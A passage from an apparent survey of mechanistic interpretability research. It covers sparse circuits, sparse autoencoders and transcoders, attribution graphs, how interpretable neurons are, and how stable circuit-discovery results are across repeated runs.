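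Retraining explains only part of the increase. When Zhang retrained a dense model without pruning it, its circuits were 0.24 percentage points larger, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The ablation method may explain some of the rest, because pruned models lose more accuracy when random nodes are ablated. When Zhang ablated nodes by substituting values from other images instead of averages, one of the models pruned to 90% no longer had clearly larger circuits. No setting Zhang tried gave clearly smaller circuits.

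Zhang also checked that the circuits contained the weights each class depends on. He deleted 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, which cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit recovered 93% of the lost log-probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

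These results are compatible with the OpenAI ones. Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity limit can organise its computation around that limit, while pruning only deletes weights from a computation that is already organised differently. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a third approach, giving an existing model new units. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each unit reads through one column of A and writes through one row of B, and its edges are the nonzero numbers in that column and row. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, a unit with no zeros would have 3,840 edges. Exact factorisations with such dense units needed more edges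 than the sparse factorisation to preserve the same behaviour, so the saving came from the zeros, not just from splitting the matrix into units.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and retrained the nonzero values. They compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights. The two predicted text equally well, but the modified GPT-2 needed less than 1% as much training data. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size for the same effect. On the other two, IOI and Docstring, removing the circuits of the model that was sparse from the start barely changed its performance or even improved it.

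Yan and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the OpenAI finding that small circuits in sparse models are necessary. But they ranked units by gradient scores, which had produced much larger circuits than learned switches did in the OpenAI experiments. Their sparse model also had no limit on how many activations could be nonzero, whereas the OpenAI models allowed about one in four. The circuits may have failed because of these choices rather than because sparse training doesn't work on IOI and Docstring.

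## Monosemanticity and explanations built from learned features

Even a small circuit explains little if nobody can say what each of its parts responds to. Researchers look for monosemantic units, each of which responds to a single concept that people can understand. Since 2023, many have trained additional networks to extract such units from a model. In 2026, several groups argued that the model's own neurons are readable enough. Even if every unit has a clear label, the units may not cause the behaviour, and the connections between them may not be real.

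### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

"Neuron" here means a hidden unit inside an MLP block. Many neurons look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem seemed worse in language models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In a one-layer model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

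The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network has more useful concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two arrows. A later component reads a concept by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with that concept's arrow:

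- If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and cos 120° = −½ for B and C. A component that ignores negative readings gets the right answer.
- If A and B are both present, each reads 1 − ½ = ½, half the true value.

The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. This is normal in text, since most sentences have nothing to do with a given concept, such as Copenhagen or tax law. But each neuron takes part in several patterns, so it looks polysemantic.

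### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It takes the model's activations x at one point, converts them into a much longer list f in which most numbers are zero, and rebuilds x from that list. In a simple version,

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b terms to minimise

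‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i.

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the sum penalises having many features active, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of f is a feature. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn three features, one for each arrow.

Autoencoder features describe what a model represents at one point, but a circuit also has to describe how one feature produces another. If an MLP block lies between two features, the effect of the earlier one on the later one depends on the rest of the input, because the block's neurons respond nonlinearly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the block with a transcoder, which has sparse features like an autoencoder but predicts the block's output from its input. If attention and normalisation stay fixed, a transcoder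 feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a constant weight.

Learned features rebuild the activations imperfectly, and they can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found no feature that was.

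### Scoring a description

To measure how readable a unit is, researchers usually test whether a short description predicts its activity:

1. Collect passages that activate the unit strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, for example "mentions of Colorado".
3. Give the description, but not the activations, to a judge model, along with new passages.
4. Compare the judge's predictions with what the unit really does.

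In a detection test, the judge predicts whether the unit will fire somewhere in a passage. A simulation test is harder, because the judge has to predict how strongly the unit fires at each token.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran both tests on neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Detection was 95% accurate. In the simulation test, the predicted activations repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, since a description that only summarised old examples would be a poor guide to writing stronger ones.

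The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which makes the test easy. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado but is described as "American states". Random passages rarely mention any state, so the judge would still be right nearly every time. Only passages about other states, such as Utah or Ohio, would expose the mistake. The simulation result also covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

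Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabelled a feature for addition. From its activity on ordinary text, they thought it detected sums ending in 5. When they tested it on 10,000 additions, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and not other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8. They caught the error only because they could check every case in arithmetic, and they expect labels for something like refusal to be much less reliable.

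### Readable units that may not matter

A description can predict a unit's activity perfectly even if nothing in the model uses the unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons that seemed to contribute to the answer, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

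Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from the group's label. But steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had equally clear descriptions. The "state" neurons may still play a role, since other neurons may carry the same information, but their label is the main evidence that they belong in the circuit. Choosing 23 of 257 neurons for their meaningful descriptions also guarantees a readable circuit, regardless of what the other 234 do.

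A description can also miss what a unit contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the same model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is the same in both settings. Drori found that pruning changed what some nodes responded to, so a description that fits the full model may not fit the circuit.

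### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to develop the attribution graph, a graph of the steps a model takes to reach one word on one prompt. They trace these steps in a replacement model, which uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in place of the MLP blocks. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-identical features.

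In "Circuit Tracing", the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. When the CLT replaced the model's MLP blocks, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded easy cases where the original was over 80% confident, but a replacement that disagrees half the time is not yet a good substitute.

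Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate, local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at those values.
3. Wherever the CLT's output differs from the true MLP output, add the difference back as an error node.
4. Draw an edge from each active unit to each later one it affects, with a strength equal to the source's activation times the weight between them.
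5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions.

Before step 5, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original, because step 3 adds back everything the CLT got wrong. A perfect match is therefore no evidence for the graph. What matters is how much of the answer passes through error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Two scores measure this, after rescaling the strengths of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1:

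- The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node.
- The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight for nodes that influence the answer more.

Suppose the answer gets 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error node, while F gets 0.75 from a token and 0.25 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score weights the answer by 1 and F by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/(1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78. Completeness is higher because it includes partial explanations, such as the answer's input from F, while the replacement score drops each time an error node supplies part of the input along a path.

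In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, the CLT scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning lowers the scores further. For another prompt, completeness was 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 in one with 27.

Neither score covers attention, since step 2 fixes the attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. Error nodes can be just as damaging. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request to write malware, almost every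 node on the garbled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

### Perturbing the original model

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues checked it by changing features in the original model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

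When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit and kept the tens. But suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same logic, adding 6 to 6, would predict 92.

These checks are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, a direct edge from one feature to another is almost certain to pass, because the experiment applies the same weight that defined the edge. Only effects further along the chain provide a meaningful test. Ameisen and colleagues also usually perturbed whole groups of features, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

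A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences between them grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs therefore seem more trustworthy over a few layers than across the whole model.

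### When readable features give the wrong mechanism

Other groups have built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, they have reproduced many of the original findings. This is some evidence that the software works, but groups that use the same kind of transcoder could share its errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies one such error in a toy model whose mechanism the researchers knew because they had set its weights by hand.

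The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. It has two MLP layers:

- The first computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0.
- The second computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no second-layer features. Instead, four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is "true", and wrote the answer directly. The CLT's circuit is therefore a one-step lookup table, while the real model first computes whether each pair differs. Comparing outputs can't reveal this mistake, but changing e in the original model can,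 because the answer changes even though the CLT's circuit has no connection from e to the answer.

The training objective favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise a feature according to the combined length of everything it writes. If a feature writes to two layers with strength 1 each, that length is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while two separate features with strength 1 would have a total penalty of about 2. An early feature that is already active can therefore write to later layers with a smaller added penalty than a new feature would bring, and the CLT reduces its total penalty by leaving out the intermediate step.

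Whether this happens in real language models is less certain. In GPT-2 small, CLTs had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two also produced different circuits for how Gemma 2 (2B) recites a standard software licence. The licence lists what a user may do, and "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is followed by "sell". The per-layer transcoder circuit contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these made the model output "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT circuit contained no such features and looked like pure memorisation.

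The steering results favour the per-layer account, since a feature that works on an invented licence isn't just part of a memorised text. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the per-layer transcoders could also have errors. The toy model has only 16 inputs, so a lookup table for it needs few entries, but a lookup table might not be feasible for most of what a language model does.

### Back to neurons

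One way to avoid unfaithful replacements is to build circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because earlier comparisons used an MLP block's outputs, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the block's hidden units instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, they found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, and that ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. SAE circuits needed about as many features. This seems to conflict with *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where neuron circuits in Gemma 2 had ten times as many units as feature circuits, so the advantage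 of features may depend on how researchers select the units. They also point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs only with neurons above an activation threshold, and never ran their tracing method on ordinary neurons.

Even a small circuit of neurons may be hard to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the stronger claim that most neurons are understandable. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

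Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, had mistaken the orderly growth of neurons for an arbitrary packing of features. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The 90% figure is therefore hard to interpret, because one must decide whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are the same thing. Cammarata himself says the figure depends on this decision and on how many weak activations one counts.

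To make the case more measurable, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

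Two replies on LessWrong question how far the sparsity result extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token, which is what matters to someone reading a circuit, rose about twentyfold. The 7.8% figure also comes from a favourable case, because Tigges and colleagues counted only neurons in the parts of the model chosen for each token and left one part that is always active untouched.

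testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which prompts one tests. People wanted interpretability largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, and an average over ordinary text says little about those. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), a rise of 2.9% lowers the probability of the right token by about 6% on average. That average could hide a complete failure on one prompt in a thousand.

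There is strong evidence from several groups that neurons are far easier to interpret than people thought in 2023. It doesn't settle whether superposition exists, because a neuron can have one main function while the model also stores information in weaker patterns across many neurons. The tests on strong activations would miss those patterns.

### Readable units with misleading connections

Superposition also affects the connections between units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and calculated the direct weight between every pair of units, including input tokens, features and output tokens. Thousands of units share the 256 dimensions, so many must overlap, like the three arrows in the plane. As a result, the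 calculation gives large weights between unrelated units.

For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner, Wu and Batson call this an interference weight. The transcoder can't have caused it, because this path runs straight from an input token to an output token.

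They measure each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight scores below zero. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities in either direction, which they estimate as

½ · E[Var_p(a)],

where a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, p is the list of output probabilities, and E is the average over the data. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token, the variance is 4p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.5. For one with a probability of 0.0001, it is about 0.0002. This is how "utions" can have the largest weight and almost no effect, since other parts of the model make it very unlikely.

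The largest weights were sometimes informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights were misleading for a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. The largest positive ones made it look as if the feature tracked the token's position in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The useful connections were negative ones from other kinds of blank space, which stopped the feature from firing in the wrong place.

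Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the calculation had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, so about 50 million remain even after the larger cut. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better filter would not help much, because nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. They think progress will require different units.

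Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem of interference weights, because they show only connections between units that are active on the prompt. But each graph explains only one prompt, so a researcher who wants a general account of the model still has to deal with interference weights.

### Describing single weights

In a model with few nonzero weights, one can try to describe the weights themselves. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on MLP weights from the sparse code model that Leo Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, and from Drori's models of simple stories. For each weight:

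1. Set it to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model for 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each written as a short Python test, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Keep the weight only where the description applies, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back (the recovery).
4. Keep the weight only where the description does not apply, and measure the same thing (the inverse).
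5. Accept the description if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only where the description applies gives a loss of 2.3401, the recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else gives 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1, and the description passes. Unlike detection and simulation scores, this test measures where the unit affects the model's predictions, so a weight that has no effect can't score well just because its description is neat.

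Overall, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have one short description that holds. The share depends on how strict the test is. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on one sample of new text and the share that passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
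| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses the more lenient figures, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions also moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, so the absolute numbers mean little. The four models ranked in the same order under every language model and threshold tested, so the advantage of sparse models is much better supported than the rates themselves.

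Descriptions of weights can also be more specific than those of neurons. One neuron in the OpenAI model fires mostly on numbers, so researchers would normally label it "detects digits". Its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But these descriptions only cover when a weight matters. A researcher can know that a weight matters at "import" and "from" without knowing what the model does with it there.

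## Stability when discovery is repeated

Most of the circuits described so far came from a single run of a discovery method. If a second run on fresh prompts returns different edges, it is hard to claim that the first set produces the behaviour, even if every part has a clear label. High readability scores don't show that a result will repeat. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The autoencoders' features could still get high detection scores, but new random seeds did not produce the same features.

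Structural stability is the extent to which a method returns the same circuit when a researcher repeats the search. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges contain 140 distinct edges in total, so J = 60/140 ≈ 0.43. The index is low whenever the circuits differ greatly in size. For example, a 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one scores only 0.1. Chance alone produces much lower scores, and the formula in *Explanation Multiplicity* gives about 0.003 for two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small.

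### What can change between runs

| What changes | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | Draw a new sample, or generate new prompts by the same procedure |
| Wording | Paraphrase the prompts, or use another template |
| Random seed | Repeat a search that involves chance |
| Ablation type | Use zeros, averages or values from another prompt |
| Aggregation | Combine an edge's scores across prompts by sum or by median |
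| Pruning rule | Change the threshold or the number of edges to keep |

A circuit for a whole task shouldn't depend on the seed or on which prompts were sampled. But it can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed that zero and mean ablation test different things, so circuits found with each can differ without either being wrong.

The size of the units also affects stability. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran circuit discovery with five seeds on ESM-3, a language model for proteins. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons.

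Researchers can also retrain the model itself from a new seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable across retrained models. This instability limits how well a circuit found in one model describes another, but it isn't evidence that the circuit misdescribes the model it was found in.

### How far EAP-IG circuits move

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They tested EAP-IG on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They varied the prompts by resampling the original dataset with replacement (bootstrap resampling), generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts.

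The table gives results from the final version of the paper (2026). Circuit error is how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The published averages for paraphrasing leave out subject–verb agreement, so the last two columns average only the five combinations of model and task with results for all three changes.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard, published | Error, published | Jaccard, same five | Error, same five |
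| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling existing prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. The difference may also come from mixing datasets, because they used both a ready-made IOI dataset and a generator. Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under bootstrap resampling but on only 15% with new datasets. If the bootstrap used the ready-made prompts, EAP-IG may have just done badly on them.

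These circuits were also very small. The search started with 30 edges and added more only if no path led from input to output. After pruning, the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had between 3 and 33 edges. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8 = 0.75, so a single borderline edge can make a circuit look unstable. When a circuit's predictions usually differ from the model's, its instability is weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be stable.

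To find where the instability came from, Méloux and colleagues ablated edges in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's true effect was often about half its mean, so some of the variation comes from the model itself. For EAP's gradient estimates of that effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the method's settings changed the circuits most, although this comparison measured overlap with one typical circuit instead of averaging over pairs of circuits. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, replacing mean ablation with values from the corrupted prompt reduced the overlap to 0.57. Taking the median of the edge scores instead of their sum reduced it further, to 0.09. Yet six of the seven settings tested gave a circuit error of 19% or 20%.

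The searches were still far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of them. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model-task combinations in their bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small would pass. They also distinguish instability from non-uniqueness, which researchers found in small XOR networks and which would remain even with unlimited data.

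Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to how EAP-IG combines its gradients. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's signal. Their method, CEAP, takes each step between the corrupted and clean inputs separately, and multiplies its gradient by the change during that step. Suppose the signal rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0:

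- EAP-IG scores the edge at 10 × (1 + 0)/2 = 5.
- CEAP scores it at 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9.

CEAP gives more weight to gradients taken where the signal is changing most. When Wu and colleagues resampled the prompts across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

Better scores didn't remove the effect of wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can list every way to phrase the task. The low overlap between templates seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They may have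 found higher overlap because they averaged edge scores over whole datasets, and an average over several templates can stay stable even if each template uses different edges.

### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits that share few edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. It must continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the model's training data. Four conditions each used words from a single band, and a fifth mixed the bands. The rule for finding the answer was the same in all five. The researchers ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

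Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but by at most 0.03, which is only weak evidence that the models handled rare and common words differently. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when the band stayed the same.

ACDC's step-by-step pruning may explain this. If either of two routes can perform the same function, removing one makes the other essential, and a small difference between prompts can decide which one ACDC removes first. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes a similar effect in vision transformers, where small differences in the choice between similar components compound.

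To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy. If those edges were useful only for that band, they should help little on the others. In Pythia-1.4b, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. The gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the edges' own band in this model, and at least 81% in all five models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

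The paper is unclear about which edges this test added. It defines them as edges found in only one condition, but in every model the gain equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Elsewhere, the paper reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test may therefore have added every edge in a band's circuit outside the core. If so, the result shows that whole circuits work across bands, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to each band.

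Two other results support a shared mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. In the same models, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. The answer followed the copied signal at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

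A finding of no difference is only useful if the method could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. On these models, the same procedure gave an overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not contribute to the other. The procedure can therefore detect a sharp division between mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler one, such as two bands using the same edge at different token positions.

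The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the bands of more common words were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. The full model was at least 93% accurate on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since circuits from the rarer bands had more edges. When they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, circuits again worked well across bands, but the gap reversed in four of the five models.

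### Source-level scores hide missing edges

Many evaluations were source-level, so they could not have detected these differences between circuits. Suppose a circuit includes 3 of a head's 100 outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps only those 3, but a source-level test also keeps the other 97, so the circuit can pass even if some of those 97 are essential.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect by testing the universal core both ways. In Pythia-1.4b, its accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. The inflation was 22 points in Pythia-70m, the smallest model. A circuit can therefore lack most of the edges it needs and still score nearly perfectly at source level. Because the universal core is deliberately incomplete, these figures don't measure how much source-level evaluation inflates the score of a complete circuit.

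### Which parts matter and what they compute

Instability most weakens claims about particular parts of a circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, so a single run is poor evidence that a given edge is necessary. But the connections between Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which earlier research had linked to this kind of copying, were 85% to 100% universal. A researcher could therefore be wrong about many individual edges but right about the overall computation, in which the model finds the earlier sequence and copies what came next.

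Some practical uses also don't require discovery to find the same circuit each time. Removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to 0.44% or less, so any of them could have been used to disable the copying. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of learned features in Gemma 2 (2B) to reduce toxic and sycophantic output. When the circuits were found from two different samples of examples, their edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the effect on behaviour barely changed. The method averages over all the features in a circuit, so it doesn't depend much on which individual edges are present.

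Ajay Mahale argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that different circuits are not generally interchangeable. Mahale ran gradient-based discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A program then summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many components were involved, as a company might when documenting its system for a regulator.

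The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the share of pairs that led to different statements to 59%, the largest effect of any single setting, while fixing the random seed made almost no difference. The circuits' behavior also agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

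Differences in circuit size explain part of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and two circuits of very different sizes can't have a high Jaccard index. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and recorded only the main layers, 27% of pairs disagreed, versus 38% for random circuits.

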